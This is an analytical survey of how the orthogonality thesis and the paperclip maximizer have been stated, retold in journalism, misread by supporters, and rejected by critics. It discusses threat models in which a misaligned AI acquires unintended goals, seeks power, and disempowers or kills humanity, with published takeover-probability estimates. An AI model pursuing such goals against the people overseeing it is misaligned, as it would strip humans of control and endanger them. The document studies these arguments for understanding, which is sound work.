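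Ngo attacked it on both points. He argued that developers know something about how the die is loaded, because past technology gives them some reason to expect that "we build things that do what we want". He borrowed Garfinkel's example that almost all possible ways of putting together a car leave out the steering wheel, though we can infer very little from this about the cars that people build. The commenter replied that one could as easily compare AI to an invasive species, and that the loaded die already allowed for a process that favors a small part of the space.

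The commenter then gave an analogy. Nobody knows what the surface of the farthest Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way looks like, but people can be very confident that it does not match a map of Earth, because maps like Earth's are a tiny fraction of the possible maps. This holds even though planets do not form by random draw and the one Earth-sized planet we have observed does match the map. By the same reasoning, the commenter argued, the burden of proof falls on "whoever wants to claim that AI will be fine by default".

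The analogy answers the simplistic objection that we can learn nothing from the space of possible minds because goals are not random draws. It works for planets because a matching map would need thousands of coastlines to fall in the right places, and nothing known pushes other planets toward Earth's arrangement. With AI, developers are at least trying to push toward good goals, and it is unclear how exact the match has to be.

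Ngo replied that people do not understand "the space of goal-like behaviour" nearly well enough to conclude that all goals beyond a tiny region lead to disaster. He thought the argument was circular, because its conclusion that bounded goals are rare depends on assuming that goals are normally unbounded, so that more resources always help.

The two had already argued over the goal of putting a strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else. The commenter said that even such modest goals had proved dangerous when people spelled out the details. Ngo answered that people had failed only to write the goal as a simple formula that a powerful maximizer could safely pursue. He said that he himself could hold that goal without causing a catastrophe.

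The commenter suggested that Ngo's good behavior might come from sharing human values. Suppose Ngo woke up in a giant robot on a planet of dim-witted aliens who ordered him to move a berry. If he could easily overpower them and go help his friends on Earth, he would not stop to move the berry. The story shows that a person with strong outside loyalties would be an unreliable servant to aliens, but not that most possible goals resemble those loyalties.

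By the end, the commenter gave a 50% chance that the classic arguments had made people too confident of danger, and admitted there was "a good chance" that Ngo was right about the circularity. Ngo thought the arguments had been valuable and had moved people in the right direction.

Another participant recalled that Yudkowsky had himself once dismissed alignment research because he believed that any AI smart enough to learn what is moral would act on it. Picturing human values as one possibility in a vast space helps correct that specific mistake. The same participant agreed with Ngo that "a fair number of people in the early days" had then concluded too much from discovering that others were wrong.

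## The paperclip maximizer in journalism

Journalists seldom name the orthogonality thesis, but they have retold the paperclip maximizer story for more than a decade. In the version most readers see, somebody tells a powerful AI to make paperclips and it turns the world into them. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom told it that way when they wrote about such a machine in 2003.

### The two versions of 2003

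The earliest known text about a paperclip-making AI is a message Yudkowsky sent on March 11, 2003, to the Extropians, an online discussion group about transforming humanity through technology. He described hostile AIs with nothing human about them, only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems stupid to people only because they judge it with their "full moral architectures". This is close to what Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. In the lines about paperclips, Yudkowsky doesn't explain how an AI would come to have this goal.

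Bostrom presented his version at a conference in Germany that summer. Nobody has established which of the two thought of paperclips first. Khatchadourian reported in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, that Bostrom had become active in the same discussion group in 1996.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom's 2003 conference paper, mentions paperclips twice, first in a list of ways a superintelligence could differ from a person. Bostrom thought it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist any attempt to change it. Retellings almost always omit the sentence before, where he gave a friendlier example of an inhuman motive, a superintelligence that wants above all to serve humanity and has no wish to rebel.

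Paperclips appear again in a later passage on what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers building a superintelligence might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and this "could result" in a machine that turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not say what the mistake would be, and nobody in the paper asks for paperclips. But two sentences later he warned people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, "because we might get it". This gave readers some grounds for taking the story to be about a wish gone wrong.

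The paper ended by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because superintelligence could help prevent other disasters, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology.

Bostrom's 2014 book contains a version much closer to the popular one, in which an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of maximizing paperclip production. The science writer Michael Shermer credits the book when he describes an AI "designed to make paperclips", and journalists who use similar words are following Bostrom.

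### From paperclips to squiggles

By April 2023 the editors of LessWrong's wiki had retitled their entry on the example *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. They changed it, according to a historical note in the entry, because many people thought the example was about an AI instructed to make paperclips. Those people took its lesson to be about "outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI the right goal. According to the note, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure of "inner alignment", in which humans give the AI some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that seems arbitrary to humans.

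In Yudkowsky's version, the machine's makers train it for some purpose without ever mentioning paperclips, and the training leaves it with preferences they did not choose. Once it is powerful enough, the machine looks for the arrangement of matter that best satisfies those preferences per gram. That turns out to be a molecular shape a little like a paperclip, so the machine fills the universe with them. In a 2018 tweet, Yudkowsky described such a machine's goal as one that "from our perspective seems randomly-rolled". A reader who missed "seems" could easily take this as a prediction of goals picked by chance.

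The 2003 texts do not settle whether this was the original meaning. Yudkowsky's message gives no cause for the AI's goal, and Bostrom attributed it to a design mistake. Yudkowsky remembers writing an earlier message about tiny molecular paperclips, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Apparently no one has. According to its edit history, the wiki page *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* first credited the example to Bostrom, then to conversations between the two men, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. Its historical note at first presented the inner-alignment reading as fact, but now attributes it to Yudkowsky.

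Some of the wiki's readers disliked the new name. They argued that paperclips and squiggles had become separate ideas with separate lessons, and that a shared origin did not make one of them the correct version. One reader said that nobody believes the paperclip story is exactly what will happen, but the squiggle story looks like a theory of what an AI would really do. The reader asked where anyone had argued that squiggles were more likely than anything else.

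Renaming the paperclip maximizer the "squiggle maximizer" makes it more tempting to read the example as a forecast. The entry's historical note explains that paperclips suited the example partly because anyone is "very unlikely" to build such a machine, but a squiggle produced by botched training sounds more like something engineers should expect. The entry's conclusions also go well beyond possibility, stating that an AI not specifically programmed to be benevolent "will be almost as dangerous" as a malevolent one. A journalist who looked up the example there would find it already worded as a forecast.

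### Three uses of the example

Writers use the paperclip maximizer to show that a very clever agent could have a silly goal, to warn about badly worded instructions, or to describe a likely future. Only the first use illustrates the orthogonality thesis.

The warning about instructions is often called the King Midas problem. In the Greek myth, Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, then finds that he cannot eat. An AI might likewise carry out a request literally and ruin whatever its owner forgot to mention. In his book, Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation". A review published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains the term as achieving a harmless-looking goal in a way the AI's programmers did not foresee.

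Somebody who rejected the orthogonality thesis could still worry about a machine following a badly worded instruction, since even a fairly stupid machine can do that. The thesis also covers machines that nobody instructed. Bostrom's 2003 paper suggested addressing bad wording by having the superintelligence work out what people really meant, but that would help only if the machine already had the goal of doing what they meant.

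Defenders of the thesis have themselves encouraged the Midas reading. Conn reported in *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Yudkowsky, speaking at a 2016 conference, compared an out-of-control AI to the broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life. Mickey tells the broom to fetch water, and it keeps going until the room floods.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, do make a forecast about AI goals. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that a superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". They list this as a separate claim, and they predict wrong goals in general rather than paperclips.

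The story's ending, in which everyone dies, comes from instrumental convergence, because people are made of matter the machine could use. Yudkowsky once challenged the economist Bryan Caplan with a list of claims about AI. He put orthogonality first and used the paperclip maximizer to illustrate the next item, instrumental convergence. So a retelling that doesn't mention orthogonality may still use the example as its defenders do.

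### Retellings from 2014 to 2026

Some earlier press accounts explain the example well. *Frankenstein's paperclips*, published in *The Economist* in June 2016, tells the story and then gives its "serious point", that AIs "need not have human-like motives or psyches". Bostrom had used the example to make the point about motives. The article's subtitle adds that "techies" do not expect AI to run out of control, so the writer evidently saw that one can accept the point without forecasting disaster.

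Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, opens more dramatically, suggesting that humanity's end "may come" from a superintelligence that just wants more paper clips. But Chen explains that Bostrom invented the example to expose flaws in how people imagine superintelligence, which they tend to picture as an especially clever math nerd. Melanie Mitchell's 2022 column in *Quanta Magazine* went further by quoting the thesis itself alongside the paperclip example.

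By 2023 the King Midas reading was common. *Can We Stop Runaway AI* (2023), Matthew Hutson's essay for *The New Yorker*, introduced the Midas problem by name and used paperclips to illustrate it. In this example of bad instructions, someone asks an AI to maximize paperclip production, and it takes over the world. The same paragraph describes a failure closer to Yudkowsky's version, but without paperclips. The mathematician Spencer Greenberg told Hutson that evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, yet they have sex in ways that produce no children, and that an AI designed to serve people could similarly end up pursuing "novel goals".

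Ezra Klein did the same that year in a *New York Times* column, which the Genetic Literacy Project excerpted. In Klein's version, someone tells a powerful system to make more paper clips and it "starts destroying the world". He used the story to introduce the question of whom these machines would serve, which he thought might be more pressing.

The Midas reading still appeared in December 2026, when Live Science published an extract from Toby Walsh's book *God AI*. The headline of Walsh and Osborne (2026), *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, refers to a mismatch between "human prompts" and a "ruthless" AI, and the summary attributes this to "a poorly thought out prompt". The word "prompt" updates the Midas story but moves it further from the thesis, because a prompt is a request that a user types into a chatbot, not a final goal.

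The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used strawberries instead of paperclips in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. He took up an example that Elon Musk had given to *Vanity Fair*, in which an AI assigned to pick strawberries "might decide" to destroy civilization and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technologists believe in this danger because their own companies already behave that way, growing as fast as they can and crushing competitors.

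Chiang made two objections to the scenario, only one of which conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that one could imagine superintelligence taking "almost any form with equal justification", such as a kindly genie or a mathematician absorbed in obscure theorems. This is a reasonable objection to a forecast, which would need a reason to expect the strawberry picker in particular, but the thesis also allows for the genie and the mathematician. Chiang also argued that a truly intelligent machine would have insight, and so "ought to realize" that covering the planet in strawberries was in nobody's interest, including its own. Under the thesis, however, such a machine could have strawberries as its only final goal, in which case it would have no other interests for the fields to harm.

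The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his site Slate Star Codex. His summary of Chiang's essay replaced the strawberries with the more familiar paperclips. Alexander agreed that corporations and superintelligences could both know that people have complex values and not care. He rejected Chiang's use of the resemblance as evidence against the danger. He pointed out that fusion power plants resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that such plants will never exist.

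In the comments, one reader thought Alexander had overlooked the "almost any form" argument. Another replied that if a superintelligence is equally likely to take any of a billion forms, only someone lacking imagination could think most of them safe. This is the same idea of a random draw from possible minds, this time from someone worried about AI.

The table covers the headlines or passages that describe the paperclip maximizer and adds IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing...* (2026). None of the six names the orthogonality thesis.

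| Retelling | Use of the example | Has "could" become "will"? |
|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein's paperclips*, 2016 | A clever agent could have a silly goal | No; an imagined story in the present tense |
| Chiang, 2017 | A supposed future, which Chiang doubts | No; "might" and "could" |
| Hutson, 2023 | Bad instructions | No; a "thought experiment" in the present tense |
| Klein, in the Genetic Literacy Project, 2023 | Bad instructions | No, but the present tense has no "imagine" before it |
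| IFLScience, 2026 | A harmless goal with a deadly result | No; "could" and "might" |
| Walsh and Osborne, 2026 | Bad instructions | No; "potentially" disastrous |

Six articles are too few to represent the press, but they do not support the claim that journalists turned a possibility into a prediction. Several of them did change the origin of the goal, replacing the unexplained mistake in Bostrom's 2003 paper with a user's request.

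People who treat the example as a forecast often doubt it. Erik J. Larson's essay *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) puts the forecast in its title, and its summary says that such thought experiments reveal more about human fears than about AI. Larson also discusses how Einstein, as a boy, wondered what he would see if he ran alongside a beam of light. People take that thought experiment seriously even though no one can run that fast, and they should treat Bostrom's original point about motives the same way. However, his later passage about the programmers' mistake describes something that might happen, so it is fair to ask how likely it is.

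In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk*, the programmer Jeff Kaufman looked for a scenario that would make him say "yes, I see how that could happen", and found the paperclips and the other examples "kind of silly". He quoted Bostrom's 2003 paper, but joined its two paperclip passages with an ellipsis that omits the programmers' mistake and the words "could result". Kaufman was right that this shortened version is a poor scenario, because it describes a machine that might exist and how it consumes the Earth without explaining how anyone came to build it.

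### Why the paperclips travel

The orthogonality thesis is hard to retell because its meaning depends on small qualifying words such as "more or less" and "in principle". The paperclip example is easier to retell because it has a plot and a familiar object. Khatchadourian described some of Bostrom's best arguments as "simple, toylike, a pleasure to consider", and observed that the press had caricatured both sides of the AI debate, with headlines announcing either doom or a reprieve. A paperclip apocalypse suits the doom headline and is easy to joke about. LessWrong users did so early on, naming their imaginary maximizers Clippy after the animated paperclip in old versions of Microsoft Office. Since 2017 people have also been able to play as the machine in a browser game, *Universal Paperclips*.

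Journalists can also fit the example into a story their readers already know, in which somebody makes a foolish wish. If the example only illustrates that a mind could have any goal, it has no plot, so a writer is likely to add a person who orders the AI to make paperclips.

The details of the paperclip maximizer are useful to philosophers because they help people see that the case contains no contradiction, but they also make it misleading as a forecast. Adding details to a scenario cannot make it more likely. For example, a machine that has the goal of making paperclips and builds factories in space cannot be more likely than a machine that has the goal of making paperclips. But the detailed version is much easier to picture, and people may therefore think it is more likely.

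Squiggles have not caught on as paperclips have. On September 12, 2026, more than three years after the wiki's editors chose the new name, IFLScience published its article about an AI that makes paperclips. About eight hours later, Dimitrios Amprazis followed on the Greek site Techmaniacs with a headline that translates as "A super-smart AI that just wants to make paperclips could destroy us".

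## Supporters who cite the thesis as evidence of misalignment

Some people who think AI could end in catastrophe also read the orthogonality thesis as a forecast, though unlike most readers of paperclip stories, they know the thesis by name. Sasha Cooper described this problem in the 2022 essay that separates possibility, likelihood and independence. The essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Many of the forum's readers were deciding whether to support AI safety or another cause, and Cooper worried that a misunderstanding of the thesis was biasing their choice.

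Cooper accused these supporters of a "motte and bailey" argument, in which someone makes an ambitious claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the ambitious one. Here the modest claim is the thesis itself. Cooper described two ambitious claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, and the second is that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so AI will almost certainly be misaligned. Cooper found the first plausible but thought it needed evidence of its own.

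The essay followed a series of conversations in which Cooper expressed doubts about the level of risk and several effective altruists replied by paraphrasing Bostrom's line about orthogonal axes. Cooper objected that the axes only illustrate a conclusion, and that citing them answers a doubter only if they mean that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. The second objection overlooks that some of those people may have thought Cooper was assuming a smart machine would be kind, and the modest claim would be a fair reply to that assumption.

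The evidence that supporters cite the thesis this way was still anecdotal in 2026. In the comments on the LessWrong post that separates logical from empirical orthogonality, one person complained that people answer "but orthogonality thesis!" whenever somebody suggests an AI might adopt a complex, interesting goal. The other person in the exchange found this plausible and suggested remembering an example or two for next time.

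### The polls

Cooper tried to measure the confusion with two online polls, but found it hard to do so without clearing it up. The first poll asked what the thesis implies about the relationship between intelligence and final goals. Of 16 respondents, 14 chose the answer that there is no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Someone then pointed out that "no relationship" might mean only that neither strictly implies the other, which is close to what Bostrom wrote.

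In a reworded version of the poll, 10 of 13 people chose answers about theoretical possibility, which is the correct reading. But someone commented early on that the statistical answer was "clearly false", and Cooper presumed that this put people off choosing it.

Samples this small leave a wide margin of error. If the first 16 people were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would give the "no relationship" answer would be about 62% to 98%. For the share in the second poll who would choose something other than possibility, it would be about 5% to 54%. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. More likely, the wording and the stray comment changed people's answers, in which case neither poll is a good measure of what people believed beforehand.

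Cooper's best guess was that between 20% and 80% of the effective altruists who knew the thesis took it to be about independence, so this misreading could be either a minority view or the majority one.

Even a large, well-worded poll of this kind would not have measured how many people expect random or hostile goals. Goals can be independent of intelligence and still be friendly in nearly every case, so someone could choose "no relationship" and still be quite optimistic about AI.

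### Three published examples

Cooper later added three examples of the misreading from sources prominent in the movement. They turn out to be quite different from one another.

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) contains the clearest example. The paper compares spending on AI safety with spending on foods that people could produce without much sunlight, such as mushrooms, after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. Its introduction explains why many people worry about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every human task at least as well as humans. Such a system could program better versions of itself. The paper says that the system's goals "are essentially arbitrary" and that it could pursue them with great power, which "implies a potentially serious risk".

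Denkenberger and colleagues cite only Bostrom's 2012 paper for "essentially arbitrary", so they are using the thesis itself as evidence. They also write "are" where Bostrom wrote "could". Their sentence is a careless paraphrase of the thesis if "arbitrary" means "any you like", and the paper does not support it if "arbitrary" means "set by chance". Their conclusion holds either way, because a *potentially* serious risk requires only that bad goals be possible. They also had no motive to exaggerate the danger from AI, since that would have made their case for resilient foods harder to show. Within their models, they were about 99% confident that additional money would do more good if spent on resilient foods than on AI safety.

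Cooper's next example comes from *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's best-known figures. MacAskill describes a scenario in which a single AI designs better and better versions of itself until it far surpasses humanity. He writes, "Almost certainly, its aims would not be the same as humanity's aims." He makes a confident forecast in that sentence but does not mention the thesis. He was summarizing the scenario that people most closely associate with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Robin Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) quotes more of the passage, in which MacAskill adds that recent work considers a broader range of scenarios, including slower progress and takeovers by many AIs.

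"Almost certainly" is too strong as a summary of Bostrom, who wrote only that the first superintelligence "may" have a random or reductionistic goal. Cooper could not remember whether the claim was Bostrom's or MacAskill's.

MacAskill puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at around 3%, in an endnote quoted in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), a review by the forecaster elifland. The reviewer infers from the same note that MacAskill gives transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world drastically, about a 33% chance of arriving by 2100. Those figures imply about a one in eleven chance of a takeover if such AI arrives, so MacAskill did not infer near-certain disaster from the thesis. His estimate is compatible with the thesis because an AI's aims can differ from humanity's without being hostile to humanity.

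The last example is a comment by Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. Miles asked why anyone should believe "we will hit the target" without a specific reason to expect AI to come from an "extremely tiny section of an enormously broad space". Cooper took this as an explicit statement that the thesis is about independence.

The orthogonality thesis implies only that the space of possible goals is broad. In his question, Miles also assumes that a tiny part of that space is acceptable and that nobody has a specific reason to expect an AI's goals to fall in that part. This is like giving every face of a loaded die equal odds, which is sound for someone who knows nothing about the loading. Developers' efforts to build helpful systems are a specific reason to expect acceptable goals, though it may be a weak one.

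### Barns, dimes and threads

In another online exchange about the thesis, one participant granted that 99% of possible minds might not care about humans, but called this irrelevant to the chance of accidentally building a paperclip maximizer. The other replied that human-friendly minds are so rare that they are extremely hard to hit even when people aim for them. From a hundred paces, the side of a barn is an easy target even if it takes up one percent of everything a shooter could hit, but a dime stuck to the barn is very hard to hit.

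The comparison shows which quantity matters. Suppose a shooter aims at the center of a round target of radius *r*, and the shots scatter around it in a bell curve with spread σ in each direction. Then:

Probability of a hit = 1 − e<sup>−*r*²/(2σ²)</sup>

The shooter hits about 86% of the time if the target's radius is twice the spread, and about 0.5% of the time if it is a tenth of the spread. The formula doesn't include the size of the surrounding landscape. Someone who cites a small target as evidence of misalignment therefore has to compare the target's size with the developers' likely error, and the thesis doesn't provide either figure.

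Two members of the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how people who predict doom get from the thesis to their conclusion. One had usually seen them claim that a dumb AI with a silly goal, such as building squiggles, would become far more intelligent and keep the goal. The other had in mind an AI that starts with a useful goal, which shifts slightly as the AI becomes more intelligent. On this view, goals can vary in a huge number of ways and only a very narrow range is compatible with human life, so almost any shift, however small, would take the AI outside that range.

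The thread version is the stronger of the two, as the first member agreed, because it holds even if developers aim well, but it depends on the target being thin. If acceptable goals formed a thick region instead of a thread, an AI that started near the middle could drift some way in any direction and remain acceptable. The member who described the thread conceded that the argument would fail if human values were "rather large and fuzzily full-dimensional". The first member also doubted that missing the target would be fatal, since an AI with an overriding urge to shut itself down would be misaligned but harmless.

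The member who described the thread also defined the thesis correctly, as a claim about which AIs are possible. In a footnote, the member added that people who argue for likely doom mean something "somewhat stronger", namely that a generic AI built by humans will not have recognizably human values. So at least some supporters know they are making two claims.

### Whether anyone rests the case on orthogonality

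The most skeptical response to Cooper came from a commenter who knew the popular literature on AI risk well and could not recall anyone treating orthogonality as *the* reason to worry. The commenter saw it as a small part of the case and listed the arguments that well-known writers use alongside it or instead. Stuart Russell, Brian Christian and Bostrom discuss instrumental convergence or Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people optimize for it. Ajeya Cotra writes about inner misalignment, and Sam Harris writes about arms races. The commenter added that people far outside the field have never heard of the thesis.

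Other writing by supporters fits this description. The philosopher Toby Ord begins his *Nautilus* piece, *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, by noting that humans, unlike chimpanzees, control their own future because of their unique mental abilities. He then asks what would happen if machines surpassed those abilities. Holden Karnofsky does predict unintended goals in *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity*, but his reason is that training by trial and error is "slippery", and that rewards and penalties will probably not shape an AI exactly as its developers hoped.

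The reviewer of MacAskill's book is much more worried than MacAskill and shows the arithmetic. elifland multiplies six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it, to reach a 35% chance of catastrophe by 2100:

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35

The figure of 0.75 is for the difficulty of building powerful systems that do not seek power in unintended ways. The reviewer supports it by pointing to the problem of controlling an agent much more capable than oneself, and to limited progress in research. The reviewer argues from the space of values only at the last step. There, the reviewer thinks a world run by misaligned AI would be nearly worthless by human standards, because most possible values lead to such worlds. That step is conditional on AI having already disempowered humanity, so the argument is not used to predict misalignment.

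In reply to the skeptical commenter, Cooper disclaimed any view about experts, who presumably had more detailed reasons, and said the essay was about the much larger number of non-experts who donate, award grants, choose careers or advise others. Two readers offered some support. One had believed until then that the thesis was the main reason researchers were concerned. The other had never believed that, but had also never distinguished "no known law" connecting intelligence and goals from "near-0 statistical correlation", and blamed the word "orthogonality" for bringing perpendicular vectors to mind. These are only two people, and readers who felt corrected had more reason to comment. Still, their comments suggest that even when experts' arguments are sound, part of the audience may remember a cruder one.

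Another reader pointed to a list of claims that Yudkowsky wrote for Bryan Caplan, which begins with the orthogonality thesis. The reader objected that the list was compatible with AI being easy to align, and that Caplan, as "a sane human being", would never have denied that a hostile AI was logically possible. Somebody replied that the quotation left out the next part, which the reader had not seen, where Yudkowsky gave "further reasons" why the problem might be hard.

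The thesis also had more of a point in that list than the reader supposed. Few people believe that a hostile superintelligence is logically impossible, but another commenter noted that many intelligent people expect a smart enough AI to be benevolent until they examine the arguments. Caplan responded to the list by saying that AIs might well be dangerous, but only because governments would deliberately make them so. The thesis is compatible with that view, so Yudkowsky needed the further reasons to persuade him.

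### Two theses and a missing probability

Several commenters agreed that orthogonality alone shows little, but thought that together with instrumental convergence it makes AI misaligned "by default". One said this meant that "a random AI is probably not aligned", and had originally understood Bostrom's book that way.

Writing out the chance of harm shows what the combination still lacks:

P(harm) = the sum, over every goal *g*, of P(*g*) × P(harm | *g*)

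The orthogonality thesis rules out almost no goals, and instrumental convergence, if correct, makes harm likely if a machine has any of a great many of them. Neither establishes how likely people are to build a machine with a particular goal.

Suppose the most intelligent machine from either of the earlier companies does no harm if its goal is human welfare, and does harm with probability 0.9 if it has any other goal. The company whose method improves with understanding has a 0.03 chance of producing a bad goal, so its chance of causing harm is 0.03 × 0.9, or about 0.03. The chance is about 0.89 for the company with the loosely tied reward, though both theses hold in both cases.

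A commenter with a background in philosophy proposed imagining an AI at a random point in the space of goals, calculating the chance that it would be acceptable, and then adjusting that figure for evidence such as developers' intentions. The commenter expected the starting figure to be extremely low because human values probably occupy a tiny part of the space. But the figure depends on how one weights the goals, and an extremely low one can overwhelm the later evidence. Another participant said that treating all possibilities as equally likely is common in theoretical computer science. Someone replied that people have plenty of information to improve on that, starting with the fact that programmers do not want to die.

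The phrase "by default" also caused confusion. One defender used it to mean ordinary AI development with no special effort to prevent a catastrophe, which is a claim about what companies do, not about goals being drawn at random. Another participant called the phrase "murky" and suggested that ordinary development might never produce machines that pursue a goal without limit.

Cooper listed nine ways in which intelligence and good or predictable goals might go together. Cooper thought the most important was that friendly AI might be about as easy to build as any other kind, in which case most developers would build it, since hardly any want to wipe out the world. Another was that wholly alien minds might be possible but so hard to design that people would copy evolved brains instead. Cooper also suggested that a machine might be unable to model social behavior well without acquiring a real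 sense of social responsibility. Cooper did not estimate how likely any of these possibilities were, and still thought that uncertainty alone justified concern about AI safety. The possibilities are reasons to doubt that P(*g*) is spread evenly over the space of goals, and each would need its own evidence.

### How supporters explain the thesis to newcomers

Readers can get the independence reading from sources other than Bostrom. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who knew that "orthogonal" describes perpendicular lines asked a service for newcomers what the word had to do with AI. The service began its answer with vectors and the example of a thrown ball, whose position can't be inferred from its speed and direction. It then stated that intelligence and motivation "are not dependent on each other", and in the next sentence that very intelligent agents with bad goals are possible.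 The thesis is the claim that such agents are possible. But after the example of the ball, "not dependent" sounds like statistical independence, and a newcomer would have no reason to notice the difference.

Cooper sees a related weakness in Miles's popular video on the subject. Miles rejects the belief that intelligence and goals are connected by citing the philosopher David Hume's point that facts about what *is* do not by themselves settle what anyone *ought* to do. Some philosophers dispute Hume's point. Even if it is right, it shows only that learning facts need not give a machine good goals. Machines that learn more could still usually end up with better goals because of how people train them.

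Yudkowsky avoids this problem in the reference entry by calling the thesis an assertion about the "logical design space of possible cognitive agents". That description is accurate but much harder for a newcomer to follow than the example of a thrown ball.

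## Critics who reject the thesis as a description of real AI

People who cite the orthogonality thesis as evidence that AI will be dangerous give their opponents a reason to attack it. Maciej Cegłowski, Melanie Mitchell and Francis Heylighen have each attacked the thesis in the past ten years. All three state it fairly accurately at some point, but they mostly dispute how people will build AI or what goals it will probably have.

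### Cegłowski and complex motives

Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk against Bostrom's book in Zagreb on October 29, 2016, and posted the text as *Superintelligence* on the website Idle Words. The website Boing Boing was still recommending it in June 2026, under the headline *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* The post quotes his line that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment" but omits the words that follow, "given our current technology". The omission matters because researchers now run experiments on what AI systems pursue.

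Cegłowski listed six premises that Bostrom's argument needs, and the orthogonality thesis is not among them. In the Idle Words text, an AI's goals come up only in the last premise, an instrumental convergence claim that an AI will want to improve itself whatever its goals are. He added in parentheses that "they could be very weird, alien goals", but he was saying only that such goals are possible.

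A little later, Cegłowski observed that AIs in the scenarios that worry people are "evil by default", much as a plant on an alien planet would probably be poisonous. Without "careful tuning", he said, an AI would have no reason to share human values. This forecast is a reasonable summary of Bostrom's eighth chapter, which makes a similar exception for people who take special care over the machine's goals. Cegłowski did not attribute the forecast to the orthogonality thesis.

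Cegłowski did not name the thesis until his objections, in a passage called "The Argument From Complex Motivations". He took it to mean that "even very complex beings can have simple motivations". Like Bostrom's version, this is a claim about what is possible, but it covers only simple goals, while Bostrom's covers almost any goal. Cegłowski imagined a paperclip maximizer that could talk intelligently about Shakespeare and still turn its listener into paper clips. Nobody could argue it out of its values, any more than he could persuade his audience that pain feels good.

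Maciej Cegłowski rejected the orthogonality thesis. He argued that "complex minds are likely to have complex motivations" and that this "may be part of what it even means to be intelligent". These are different objections, because the first is about what is likely and the second is about what intelligence means.

The claim that a superintelligence is unlikely to have a single simple goal has some support. A mind that understands more of the world has more things to notice and care about, and humans, the most intelligent animals anyone has studied, have many competing motives. Someone who expects a superintelligence to have a single simple goal should therefore explain how it would come to have one. But this objection applies only to a forecast, and a person can accept it and still agree that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist.

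The claim about what intelligence means does conflict with the thesis. If complex motives were part of being intelligent, an intelligent machine whose only goal was paperclips would be a contradiction. But Cegłowski said only that this "may" be so, and the claim requires a broader definition of intelligence than Bostrom's, which was skill at finding the means to an end. A critic who adopts the broader definition still has to deal with a machine that is extremely good at finding means and has one simple goal, even if that machine no longer counts as intelligent.

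Cegłowski's examples are jokes, but they show how easily people attribute human motives to machines. In the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, a robot asks its maker what its purpose is, learns that it is to pass butter, and stares at its hands in despair. The robot can be disappointed only because it already wanted a grander purpose. Cegłowski also thought a paperclip maximizer would probably spend its time writing poems about paper clips. Unless the poems helped production, a machine that did so would have some goal other than making as many paper clips as possible.

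MIRI published a point-by-point reply. Its author agreed that high intelligence probably requires a complex understanding of the world, but saw no need for that complexity to "spill over into the content of goals themselves". For example, a corporation that tries to maximize its net present value (roughly, what its future profits are worth today) has a simple goal and a very complicated organization. But the people who do a corporation's thinking have complex motives of their own, which weakens the example.

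The reply is more persuasive in its example of an agent choosing between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory. If the agent ranks plans by how many paperclips they will produce, it will choose the factory, even if a human could make an elaborate case for the poetry. This shows that such an agent is coherent, but not that anyone is likely to build it. The author also pointed out that complex goals need not be humane. Even if Cegłowski's objection rules out simple goals, people could still face a machine with complex, inhuman ones.

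Cegłowski also objected to the assumption that any intelligent agent will try to improve itself or conquer the galaxy. As evidence, he said the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who did nothing but smoke marijuana and play *World of Warcraft*. This example is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, under which great intelligence can be combined with a trivial pursuit.

He also argued that people cannot even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing a flawless system of ethics into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. If he is right, developers who try will probably build machines with goals they did not intend, which makes the forecast of misalignment more plausible. MIRI's author agreed that people should not attempt it, and recommended building machines that pursue limited tasks and can tolerate their designers' mistakes.

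### Mitchell and the blueprint

Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, published her objection in her December 2022 *Quanta Magazine* column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She quoted Bostrom's definition in full, including the words "in principle", and later described the machine that people in AI alignment usually imagine. "In keeping with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis", she wrote, it becomes superintelligent without any goals or values of its own, "instead waiting for goals to be inserted by humans".

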